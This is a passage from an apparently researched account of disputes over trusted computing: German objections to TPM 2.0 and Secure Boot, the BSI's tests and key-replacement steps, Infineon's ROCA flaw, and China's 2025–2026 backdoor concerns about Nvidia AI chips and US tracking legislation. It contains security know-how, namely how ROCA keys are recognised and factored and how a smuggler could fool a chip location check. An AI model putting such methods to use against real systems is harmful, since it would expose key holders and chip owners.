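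It is also unclear how many of the chips came from China. Weis made his point conditionally, and the German company Infineon was a major supplier. The practical answer for a German authority was to ask where a particular TPM was designed, made and given its keys. The TCG's specification allows a TPM to generate its own endorsement key, which is better than the practice Weis described. The German government had demanded this in its list to the TCG a decade earlier. But a buyer cannot tell from the finished chip whether the manufacturer kept a copy of the seed.

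### Did TPM 2.0 give Microsoft or the NSA a backdoor?

Microsoft did not need a TPM to take over a Windows PC, because Windows updates already run with full access to the system. If the NSA forced Microsoft to help it read one German ministry's documents, Microsoft could sign an update that copied them and sent them out, and deliver it only to that ministry's computers. The computers would install the update because the signature was genuine. Reiter similarly warned on the FSFE list that a program signed for the NSA could pass as Microsoft's without the user noticing.

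The attack would work just as well on Windows 7, or on a PC with no TPM. The ministry could defend itself by testing updates before installing them, blocking unexplained outgoing connections or moving to another operating system, none of which depends on the TPM. Yet the officials called Windows 7 safe until 2020, which is a good reason to doubt that they were mainly worried about the NSA.

A TPM could still have given someone an additional way in. This depends on what each form of power over it would allow.

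The chip maker, not Microsoft, normally creates and certifies a TPM's endorsement key, and this key doesn't decrypt the owner's files. If the NSA had a copy of this key, it could make its own computer look like one of the ministry's laptops to a network that relied on attestation. That would be a serious problem for the network, but it would not let the NSA control the laptop remotely. Infosecurity Magazine instead described the danger as Microsoft handing TPM keys to the NSA, which would then have a permanent backdoor into every Windows 8 computer with TPM 2.0.

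A factory could also copy the separate seed that protects the owner's keys. The owner can replace that seed by clearing the TPM on delivery, but this helps only if the chip's firmware works as specified.

A backdoor in a TPM would most likely be in the chip's firmware. A secret command that releases sealed keys would be most useful against a stolen or seized laptop with an encrypted disk. One reader of the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog post *Can the NSA Break Microsoft's BitLocker?* (2015) pointed out that getting a key out of the TPM takes both the drive and the mainboard, and thought an agency would find it easier to arrange a backdoor in the operating system. A remote attacker would first need software on the computer to send the secret command, and that software could usually read the files while the owner was working on them.

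TPM 1.2 chips also had firmware that owners could not inspect, and they had been in business laptops for years. So the danger of uninspectable firmware does not explain an objection to TPM 2.0 in particular, except that Microsoft was about to put the chip in many more computers.

TPM 2.0 improved the choice of algorithms by no longer tying every chip to RSA and SHA-1. The German complaint does not seem to have been about algorithms.

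Secure Boot gave Microsoft real power because PCs that came with Windows 8 had to trust its key. Owners of x86 machines could switch Secure Boot off, but Redmondmag reported that owners of tablets with Windows RT, a version of Windows 8 for the type of processor in phones, could not. Those owners could not install another operating system unless Microsoft approved it. This is the dispute's clearest example of owners losing control, and it came from Microsoft's rules for Secure Boot, not from the TPM. The BSI examined Secure Boot separately in *SUSIv8* (2014).

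TPM 2.0 did give owners less control over whether the chip was on. Many PCs with TPM 1.2 arrived with the chip off, and the owner had to turn it on. With TPM 2.0 the chip was on from the start, and the owner could keep it off only if the computer's maker provided a way to do so.

Microsoft's certification rules made the dispute more important. In August 2013, buyers could still avoid TPM 2.0 fairly easily, because Windows 8 ran on PCs without it and the chips were mostly in business computers and tablets. But 3DCenter's *Trusted Computing ist ab 2015 Pflicht für neue PCs mit Windows 8.1* (2013) reported that Microsoft planned to make TPM 2.0 compulsory for new Windows 8.1 PCs from 2015. PC makers depend on Microsoft's certification, so the plan would make the chip standard in almost every new PC.

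Windows also took over running the chip. The Trusted Computing Group advertised that Windows Server 2012, the server version of Windows 8, provisioned and managed the TPM automatically. This is convenient for an IT department, but it means that Microsoft's software normally exercises the owner's authority over the TPM. The BSI later found in *SiSyPHuS Win10* that the ordinary settings of Windows 10 gave users no way to enter the TPM's owner authorization by hand, and that Windows did not treat a TPM as trustworthy if another operating system had taken ownership of it. Microsoft's claim that several systems could share a TPM therefore needs some qualification.

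In August 2013 there was no evidence of a backdoor, and a TPM would have been a poor choice for the remote control that Zeit Online described. The ministry's objection is much stronger if it does not rest on claims about the NSA. An authority that used Windows 8 with TPM 2.0 could not fully inspect the chip, could not count on switching it off, and had to leave its management largely to a foreign company's software. Much of this dependence on Microsoft already existed, but combining Windows 8 with TPM 2.0 made it harder to end. An owner who changed the system could lose access to disks sealed to Windows's normal boot and to services that required attestation.

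This should worry some owners more than others. A small company with no IT staff already has to trust Microsoft, so it loses little and gains better protection against malware and theft. A foreign ministry has to plan for the possibility that its supplier's government will turn against it. The BSI's distinction between these users was therefore sensible, even if it looked like backtracking at the time.

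### Snowden and the election

Edward Snowden's first disclosures appeared in June 2013. Documents he leaked named Microsoft as the first company to join PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from US internet companies. Microsoft said it only answered specific legal demands. PRISM involved data held by companies, not control over people's PCs, but its disclosure made it much easier to believe that Microsoft might secretly help the NSA.

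German politicians were under pressure to respond before the federal election on 22 September. Chancellor Angela Merkel presented an eight-point privacy programme on 19 July. The progress report, Bundesregierung's *Maßnahmen für einen besseren Schutz der Privatsphäre* (2013), is dated 14 August, six days before the Zeit Online article. By then Germany had ended old surveillance arrangements with the United States, Britain and France, and the government had invited industry and researchers to a round table in early September on strengthening Germany's "ICT sovereignty" and using more security products from trustworthy manufacturers. An old ministry paper about losing sovereignty over computers therefore matched the government's own campaign.

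The objection itself predates Snowden's disclosures, so they cannot explain it. The ministry's officials wrote their paper more than a year earlier, and the government had been demanding control since 2003. On the FSFE list, Volker Grabsch wrote that critics used to call trusted computing a bad trade of freedom for security, but people now saw it as a security risk in itself. He welcomed this as a recent change, but the officials had already made that argument in early 2012, when they wrote that confidentiality and integrity were no longer guaranteed.

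The Snowden disclosures explain much of the coverage. Beuth openly relied on them to link Microsoft to the NSA, and foreign journalists were mostly interested in that link. The source may also have leaked the papers because of the political climate at the time, though the motive is unknown.

By July 2013, manufacturers had not visibly reacted to the demands in the 2012 white paper. But within two days of the Zeit Online article, Microsoft and the TCG were both answering questions about those demands.

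## How Germany came to use TPMs after 2013

The BSI was already testing how much control Secure Boot leaves to a PC's owner when Zeit Online published its article on 20 August 2013. The study's first interim report is dated 13 August, and the BSI published the finished study in 2014. It covers Secure Boot in Windows 8 rather than the TPM, but its tests on real machines replaced some of that summer's speculation.

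The testers examined four x86 PCs, from HP, Dell, Lenovo and Medion. They checked whether an owner could switch Secure Boot off or install other keys, and whether Windows 8 and four versions of Linux would run with Secure Boot on.

All four PCs arrived with Secure Boot on, and all four let the owner switch it off. Control over the approved boot keys was more complicated, because the firmware stores several kinds of entry:

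- **Platform key:** this normally belongs to the PC's maker, who can use it to change the key exchange keys.
- **Key exchange keys:** these can belong to several companies, each of which can change the lists of approved and blocked software.
- **Approved list:** this contains certificates and hashes for software that may start.
- **Blocked list:** this contains certificates and hashes for software that may not start, even with a valid signature.

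Each PC had its maker's platform key and a key exchange key from Microsoft, so Microsoft could approve or block boot software on all of them. But an owner sitting at the PC could overrule both companies by deleting the platform key in the firmware menu, which opened all the lists for editing.

This took some skill. Only Dell's menu let the owner add or remove individual keys, and Medion's option to import keys did nothing. Owners of the HP, Lenovo and Medion machines needed separate tools, and the testers had to fix four bugs in those tools before they could use them under Linux.

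Windows 8, Ubuntu and Fedora ran with Secure Boot on. The two Linux systems could do this because Microsoft had signed their first boot loader. Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Debian needed Secure Boot turned off, or extra work. The BSI thought that no operating system supplier except Microsoft had enough market power to get its own key into most PCs. Linux users therefore depended on Microsoft, which could revoke its signature or let it expire.

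The security benefit was also limited. Among the Linux systems, only Fedora checked everything from the boot loader to the add-on modules of the kernel (the core of the operating system), and its method had gaps. On the others, an attacker with administrator rights could load an unchecked module, so the BSI saw no significant gain. It gave no final verdict on Windows 8, where the protection depended heavily on the antivirus program.

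### Replacing Microsoft's keys

The BSI also worked out how an owner could take over the keys on a PC with both Windows 8 and Debian:

1. Install both systems, and sign Debian's boot loader with the owner's key, preferably on a separate, secure machine.
2. Delete the platform key in the firmware menu.
3. Empty the approved list, then add Microsoft's certificate for Windows and the owner's own certificate.
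4. Replace all the key exchange keys with the owner's.
5. Install the owner's platform key last, because this locks the lists again.

Windows still starts on such a PC, but neither Microsoft nor the Linux supplier can use an update to block the other's system. The owner still has to trust Microsoft not to sign anything malicious with the key that remains on the approved list.

Most of the work comes afterwards. Someone has to obtain every update to the signed boot software, check it, sign it and distribute it without exposing the private key. They also have to block old versions with known flaws, whose signatures would otherwise remain valid. Delays in this process delay security updates. The BSI conceded that a full review of the source code rarely makes sense, so even these owners may end up relying on the supplier's checks.

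It compared the options like this:

| What Secure Boot checks | With someone else's keys | With the owner's keys |
|---|---|---|
| Boot loader only | No effort, low gain | Medium effort, moderate gain |
| Boot loader, kernel and modules | No effort, moderate gain | High effort, high gain |

The BSI considered it worthwhile for owners to use their own keys mainly on systems that need especially strong protection. One reason to do so was that a government might have legal means to obtain a supplier's keys, particularly if the supplier stored them abroad. This concern is a more careful version of the fear about the NSA. Owners' keys are only a partial remedy because the PC maker's firmware does the checking, and the BSI noted that a maker could deliberately build firmware that departed from the specification.

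The study also explained accidental failures more clearly than the BSI's statement of August 2013. Secure Boot cannot distinguish a malicious program from a harmless one that lacks a valid signature. If an organisation automatically installs a wrongly signed update on all its PCs, none of them will start the next time.

### German certificates for TPM 2.0

Despite its concerns about TPM 2.0, the BSI certified a TPM 2.0 chip, Infineon's SLB9665, on 17 September 2015, after tests by the German laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik (BSI 2015). The chip reached level 4 of the Common Criteria with some additions, as the Chinese NS350 later did in France. The BSI (2016) also certified a newer version of the chip's firmware.

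Germany was not listed among the countries that voted for TPM 2.0 as an international standard that same year. But the certificate showed only that the chip met security requirements written by the Trusted Computing Group. A TPM could pass even if its owner had no way to turn it off permanently.

German authorities could now buy a TPM 2.0 made by a German company, Infineon, and certified by their own government. This was about as much national assurance as a buyer could reasonably expect. Two years later, it turned out that many of Infineon's security chips, including TPMs, had been generating weak keys.

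### How ROCA worked

In January 2017, researchers from universities in the Czech Republic and Italy and a British company found that anyone could calculate the private half of certain RSA keys from the public half. They called the flaw ROCA, for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack". They traced it to a software library that Infineon had used in its chips since at least 2012 (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, *ROCA*, 2017).

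An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes p and q. Anyone who can split N into p and q can work out the private key. This is practically impossible if the primes are large and random. But Infineon's library chose only primes of this form:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is a fixed product of small primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), and the chip picks the numbers k and a. A number of this form is never divisible by any of the small primes in M, so the chip needs fewer attempts to find a prime. The shortcut also rules out most of the primes the chip could otherwise have used.

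As a small example, let M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. A prime larger than 7 can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12. If the chip picks k = 1 and a = 1 for p, and k = 2 and a = 3 for q, then p = 227, q = 503 and N = 114,181.

N itself has a remainder of 151, which is also one of the 12, because multiplying two powers of 65537 gives another power of 65537. Weak keys can therefore be recognized by their remainders. In the example, a key made from properly random primes would also have one of these 12 remainders about one time in four. With the much larger M in real chips, such a false match is extremely unlikely. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec 2017) reports that an ordinary laptop can check a key in microseconds.

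To break a key, the attacker guesses the remainder of p. If the guess is right, only k is missing, and a method by the mathematician Don Coppersmith can find it without trying every value. With the real M, there are far too many possible remainders to try. But the remainder reveals more about p than Coppersmith's method needs, so the attacker can use a smaller divisor, which has fewer possible remainders. In the example, replacing 210 with 30 reduces the 12 remainders to 4. Nemec, Sýs and colleagues call the basic method infeasible and the optimised attack practical in their slides, *Factorization of widely used RSA moduli*.

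The researchers estimated these costs for one key:

| RSA key length | Time on one processor core | Cost of rented computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $40–80 |
| 2,048 bits | 140.8 years | $20,000–40,000 |
| 4,096 bits | Not practical in 2017 | – |

An attacker can divide the work among many computers. According to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017), 1,000 rented Amazon machines would need at most 17 days to break a 2,048-bit key and 45 minutes to break a 1,024-bit one. An intelligence service would easily pay $40,000 for a ministry's signing key, though a criminal would hardly spend that much to read an ordinary person's laptop.

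The faulty library gave every RSA key it generated a recognizable structure. The chips' random number generators did not cause the flaw. The discoverers say the attack does not depend on a weak generator, although anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) suggested that Infineon had taken shortcuts with random number generation.

### What the certificates missed

Several governments had certified affected products. According to *sec-certs* (2023), the BSI certified two versions of an Infineon chip with the faulty library in 2012, and later two smartcard products built on them. The French agency ANSSI had certified Estonia's identity card. According to Nemec and colleagues, some affected devices had also been approved under FIPS 140-2, the US standard for cryptographic products, and some had reached Common Criteria level 5 with additions.

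*sec-certs* links 16 Common Criteria certificates directly to the flaw and finds 119 more that refer to those 16. Not every reference means that a product contained the faulty library, but *Chain of trust* (2024) reports that more than 10% of all Common Criteria products rely on the security functions of a dozen chips. A buyer who uses several certified brands may therefore still depend on one supplier's parts.

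The researchers told Infineon about the flaw at the beginning of February 2017, and an Austrian provider warned all EU members on 20 June. The warning named two smartcard products and the company that had assembled them, but not the maker of the chip. Estonia's card used a different Infineon chip with the same library, so even someone who followed the references between certificates would not easily have found that the card was affected. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with the card. It blocked the affected cards on 3 November.

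For TPMs, the damage depended on how people used the keys. Someone who broke an attestation key could use any computer to sign false reports that the relying party would accept. Disk encryption was at risk if it relied on a weak key, though the attacker would also need the encrypted data from the disk. Elliptic-curve keys were safe, as were RSA keys that the owner had generated elsewhere and imported.

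Microsoft, Google and several PC makers published updates and instructions. The BSI (2017) certified new firmware for Infineon's SLB9665 on 4 August, ten weeks before the researchers announced the flaw. Judging by the timing, this was probably the repaired version. If so, the versions certified in 2015 and 2016 had the flaw. New firmware could not strengthen keys a chip had already generated, so owners also had to replace those keys.

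Nobody has shown that Infineon weakened the keys on purpose, and it could have taken the shortcut just to save time. But the flaw survived for about five years, even though a German company had made the chips and German and French authorities had certified products that contained them. The researchers, who had much less access than the official evaluators, found it by studying the statistics of a large number of keys, without taking a chip apart or reading the library's code.

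Certificates are still somewhat useful. In *sec-certs*, products with higher assurance levels tend to have less severe known vulnerabilities (a correlation of −0.28), but hardly fewer of them. France's ANSSI also certified a flawed chip. In a later case called TPM-Fail, attackers could recover a secret signing key from that chip, a TPM made by STMicroelectronics, by timing fewer than 40,000 signatures.

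Outsiders found the ROCA vulnerability from public keys alone, which is encouraging, but the same method might not expose a deliberate backdoor. A careful saboteur would avoid leaving a fingerprint that anyone can check in microseconds.

### From Windows 10 to Windows 11

The BSI continued to certify Infineon's TPMs after ROCA, starting with further firmware for the SLB9665 in April 2018 (BSI (2018)). It also commissioned the security company ERNW to study Windows 10 so that it could recommend safer settings. BSI's *Work Package 5* (2019), published that March, covers the TPM and Secure Boot. A passage quoted in Firmware Security's *CERT-Bund* (2019) shows that the BSI required ERNW to concentrate on TPM 2.0.

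ERNW examined how Windows uses the TPM during startup, and what an administrator can configure and log. It found that owners could not enter the TPM's owner authorization by hand under the ordinary settings. In another part of the project, the BSI looked for the cause of a flaw in a Secure Boot policy, a set of instructions that the Windows boot manager reads at startup. An attacker could use such a policy to switch off important integrity checks. Owners who had left Secure Boot to Microsoft therefore had to rely on Microsoft to program it correctly, as well as on its good intentions.

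The BSI turned the results into settings that administrators could import directly, and federal authorities were among the main intended users, according to ADMIN Magazine. The BSI was now helping the federal administration to configure Windows with TPM 2.0, a combination that officials at the economics ministry had called unacceptable for the administration in early 2012, when it was still being planned.

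Windows 11 left federal offices less choice because it requires TPM 2.0, and Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025 (Muratovic, 2026, *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) 2.0 in Cyber-Sicherheit, Anwendung und Kritik*). An office that kept using ordinary Windows PCs therefore had to use TPM 2.0. Its main alternatives were Linux and Microsoft's exception for custom orders, which also matters in China.

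In 2025 the BSI certified two newer Infineon models, the SLB9672 and SLB9673, which shows that it still accepted the TPM. The certificate is valid until July 2028, according to sec-certs. The certification fits the government's 2013 campaign for "ICT sovereignty", but it does not show how many federal offices use these chips.

The expiry of Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates showed how much PC owners still depend on the company. The four PCs in the BSI's 2014 study all contained Microsoft certificates from 2011, the first of which expired in June 2026. PCs without new certificates may still start but miss later updates to their boot software. heise online's *Prepare for an impact* reported that PCs, including those with Linux, needed new certificates to keep starting, but when the BSI's testers set the clock on the Dell PC past the expiry date of its platform key, Secure Boot worked as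 before. An owner who had removed Microsoft's key exchange key would have had to install the new certificates by hand, because Microsoft could no longer change the PC's list of certificates.

### What became of the conditions of 2012

The government got some of what it had asked for, mostly for Secure Boot:

| Condition | Secure Boot on ordinary PCs | TPM 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete control for the owner | Largely possible, with expert work | Not met |
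| Switched off on delivery | Not met | Not met, except in special orders |
| Owner can switch it off later | Met on all four PCs tested | Only if the PC's maker allows it |
| Informed consent to outside control | Realistic for large organisations | Realistic for large organisations |

In practice, the government appears to have stopped requiring that devices be delivered with the functions switched off. The BSI kept certifying TPMs that start switched on, and in 2014 it accepted Secure Boot's default setting as a given. The option to switch the functions off after delivery has remained more useful for Secure Boot than for the TPM, because an owner who switches off the TPM may no longer meet the requirements of Windows 11.

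Large buyers did best, because a ministry can order PCs with the TPM disabled and pay staff to manage its own boot keys. The buyer of a single laptop has the same right to replace the keys, but would have to find the tools, learn to sign boot software and repeat the work after updates. In practice, the control most people have is the ability to switch Secure Boot off.

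## China's objections to security functions in Nvidia's AI chips, 2025 and 2026

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the US company Nvidia over possible backdoors in its H20 AI chip, nineteen years after HP and Dell withdrew their PCs with TPMs from China. Nvidia's graphics processors train and run much of the world's AI. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with performance just below the limits in US export rules. The US government blocked the chip anyway in 2025, then let sales resume about two weeks before the summons, according to the CTV News article *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

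The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), gave three grounds, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates roughly as follows:

- Serious security problems had recently come to light in Nvidia's computing chips.
- US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" functions in advanced chips for export.
- US experts on AI had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

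Only the claim about security problems is about a fault in chips Nvidia was already selling, and the CAC did not name the fault or say who found it. The points about lawmakers and experts are about what the US government might order Nvidia to do, and whether Nvidia could do it. The CAC worried that a foreign government might use the chips to locate or stop Chinese computers, which is a more specific concern than the 2006 objection to foreign TPMs.

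According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the CAC cited China's laws on network security, data security and personal information when it told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit proof. The CAC did not say publicly what would count as proof. Firmware code and design documents would have given only limited assurance, as they do for a TPM. The CAC does not seem to have published Nvidia's submission or its own conclusions.

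### The US bill behind the summons

The lawmakers' proposal was the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in such chips before export. Exporters would have to report any chip that turned up in the wrong place, reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The department could also keep a record of where each exported chip was and who used it.

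Foreign owners had more reason to worry about a study that the bill ordered. Within a year, the department had to examine ways to check what work chips were doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could mean slowing them down or stopping them. If the department judged any of the methods appropriate, it then had two years to make them compulsory for exported chips.

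So the CAC was right about tracking and had some reason to worry about remote shutdown. But Congress had not passed the bill, and the House sponsors were already considering a looser version. The U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, listed on-site audits and certificates from US companies as alternatives to an electronic location check.

The bill might not have applied to the H20. It covered chips in certain export-control categories, and Nvidia designed its chips for China to fall just below the thresholds, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) points out.

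### How location verification works

A chip can help to show where it is without a satellite receiver. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times how long the signed reply takes. It then uses the delay to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. The method resembles attestation by a TPM, except that the server also times the reply.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

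greatest distance = 200 km/ms × round-trip time / 2

A reply after 10 ms therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. If Nvidia sold a chip to a data centre in Singapore and a smuggler moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 ms, even over a perfectly straight cable. A reply after 10 ms would show that the chip was not in Shenzhen.

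The owner can delay a reply and make the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A slow reply is weak evidence of smuggling because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 2 ms, only 8 of the 10 ms are left for travel, and the chip must be within 800 km. But the server's operator can subtract those 2 ms only if they are certain that nobody can make the chip sign faster.

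The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would need to receive the chip's reply in under 2 ms to rule out that the chip had been moved across the border. Several landmarks in different directions narrow down the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

A smuggler could also cheat with a fast enough radio link. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip up to 1,500 km away could still answer in 10 ms. Copying the private key out of the chip would be much worse, because any computer near the landmark could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Whoever runs the server has to trust Nvidia to have protected the key, much as a company that checks laptops has to trust the maker of their TPMs.

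A location check requires regular contact with an outside server, through software that the owner may be unable to inspect fully. The check by itself does not read the owner's data or stop the chip. An owner who distrusts the software can disconnect the chips from the internet, but the check then fails.

Remote shutdown requires more than a location check. If a chip stops only when it receives a command, its owner can prevent the shutdown by blocking the network connection. Shutdown is harder to prevent if the chip needs a new signed permission every month, because the chip stops when no permission arrives. The supplier could add the location check to such a system by issuing permissions only to chips that pass it. The 2025 bill did not describe this design, but its study of ways to modify chips could have covered it.

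### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia immediately denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The following week it published a longer reply in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware (*Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*).

In its reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia told Chinese customers that its chips had no kill switches and US policymakers that they should not require them. Nvidia argued that any built-in way to disable a chip would be a permanent flaw that owners could not remove and attackers would eventually find. It compared such a mechanism to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

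Nvidia's main historical example was the Clipper chip of 1993, an NSA encryption chip with key escrow that gave the government access. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Nvidia argued that the mere existence of the government's access had undermined users' confidence.

Nvidia's denial is some evidence that the H20 has no kill switch, because Nvidia would lose a great deal of business if someone found one. But its reply cites no outside inspection of the chip, and a company cannot promise what its government will order next year, an uncertainty that the pending bill made unusually clear.

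Nvidia also distinguished hardware backdoors from "optional software features, controlled by the user", such as tools for finding a lost phone. This distinction became important later. Nvidia supported diagnostic and monitoring software used with the user's knowledge and consent. A location check could meet this standard if the customer could refuse it.

### The bill's progress to December 2026

By the end of August 2025, a House amendment had extended the deadline for location verification from 180 days to a year (U.S. House, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The previous week, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The bill had strong support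 from both parties, though reports of the vote differ. Bloomberg Government describes a voice vote, while Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives a count of 42 to 0.

Some supporters described the Chip Security Act in terms that were unlikely to reassure the CAC. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, the chairman of the House committee on China praised the bill for "denying our adversaries access to computing power".

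The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raised an objection closer to Nvidia's, arguing that location functions could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. The original bill directed the Commerce Department to study this risk, but only for the additional mechanisms, not for the location check itself.

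In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, offered a milder text for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It differs from Cotton's original on several points that matter to a foreign owner:

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Electronic location check | Required | One option among several |
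| Checking what chips compute | Department must study it | Not mentioned |
| Altering illegally acquired chips | Department must study it | Not mentioned |
| Kill switch | Not ruled out | No instruction to require one |
| New hardware for location checks | Not ruled out | No instruction to require it |

Under the June text, the Commerce Department could accept periodic audits, statements by trustworthy companies that all chips are accounted for, or timed replies to a landmark server. Rehman (2026) noted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's similar March text called for periodic rather than random inspections, so owners might be able to hide evidence beforehand.

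The clause on kill switches provides only that nothing in the amendment directs the department to require one. It does not ban them or limit the department's other powers, so a Chinese regulator could reasonably want a stronger assurance. The amendment also exempts chips inside the United States, so American owners would not have to accept the requirements it places on foreign owners.

Its drafters seem to have expected some resistance from buyers. The department would have to explain how the rules could work in countries that restrict sending data abroad. It could also waive the rules if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and other conditions were met, including that existing export-control powers had not dealt with the competition from foreign chips.

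In July 2026 the Senate's negotiators planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip export bills to their version of the defence bill, according to Senator Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that by late August the three measures were in the Senate version and conservative groups were pressing House leaders to keep them. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

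The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that with Scott's approval, the sponsors had the support of every leading lawmaker they needed. But the negotiators had not yet released the final defence bill, and Congress still had to vote on it, so no US law required location verification in early December 2026.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

By then Nvidia had built a tracking system, although Congress had not required one. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The software could also show which country a chip was in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia confirmed this capability to Reuters but would not say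 whether the software could prevent smuggling.

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could implement the Act's tracking requirements. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not answer *MIT Technology Review*'s questions. But his account is quite believable, because Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence compares communication delays and other server data with each chip's authorised location. It already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

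The CAC's claim that tracking technology was mature therefore looks more plausible now than it did in July 2025. This does not show that the H20 had a hidden tracker, because Nvidia could have written the software later. Fleet Intelligence also does not support the CAC's claim about remote shutdown, because none of the reports on the software describes a shutdown function.

Fleet Intelligence was optional at first. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the software is free and that Nvidia presented the requirement as a way to combat smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region have to join the monitoring programme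 to become official Nvidia partners. Faisal adds that US government auditors could use the data.

A neocloud in Malaysia that declined monitoring would therefore probably lose its partner status, and perhaps its supply of chips. Other customers still seem to have a choice. Nvidia's terms have turned monitoring from an option into a requirement for partners without a law, roughly as Microsoft's certification rules did with the TPM.

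This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reply to the CAC. The neocloud knows about the software, which is separate from the hardware and is not known to be able to stop a chip, so by these standards it is not a backdoor. But the software is no longer optional for that customer, and the information may go to a foreign government. A Chinese official could fairly point out that, at least for this group of customers, Nvidia's promise of user control lasted about sixteen months.

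Chinese officials do not seem to have responded publicly to the new requirement in its first few days. In July 2026, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, had responded to the three bills by accusing the United States of disrupting global supply chains and "hobbling Chinese companies" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The report does not quote him on backdoors, but two of the bills were about sales of chips and chipmaking machines, so the omission is only weak evidence that tracking had stopped worrying China.

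### From questions to restrictions

After the summons, Chinese authorities had by 12 August 2025 sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), which relied on unnamed sources. The authorities advised most strongly against using the chip for government and national security work, including such work by private companies.

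The Congressional Research Service reports that China then effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In September, while other Chinese regulators were discouraging customers from buying Nvidia's chips, the market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 antitrust review. Those terms require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its graphics processors.

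In January 2026 China reportedly extended the restrictions to the H200, a more powerful chip that the United States had decided to let Nvidia sell in China. Chinese server makers and technology companies received a customs notice to halt imports, according to MLex's *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026). MLex did not identify its sources, and it is unclear how long the notice applied or whether officials made exceptions.

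MLex also reported a separate ban on a range of foreign cybersecurity software. A state that fears backdoors has reason to worry about such software, which often has deep access to a computer and receives updates from its maker. It can do more harm to an ordinary office PC than a TPM can. But MLex linked both measures to geopolitical tension and China's push for self-sufficiency, so the ban alone does not show that officials had found something wrong with the programs.

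Nvidia kept selling chips in China despite the restrictions. According to Faisal, it earned $2.4 billion there in its most recent quarter from less advanced chips, although it had stopped selling the H200 under US licences.

### Security, industry and bargaining

The only detailed explanation China has published is the CAC's notice on the H20, which is about security. The August 2025 advice supports that explanation because it was reportedly strictest about government and security work, as would be expected if officials feared that the United States could stop or track the chips. Their concern also extended beyond Nvidia. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the government as wary of US control over its supply of advanced chips and says that Nvidia's US rival AMD had to offer reassurance too.

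China reportedly had industrial reasons as well. The Congressional Research Service writes that Chinese policy restricts foreign companies' access to the market as Chinese companies become more capable. Restrictions on Nvidia leave more orders for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, whether or not an H20 contains a backdoor.

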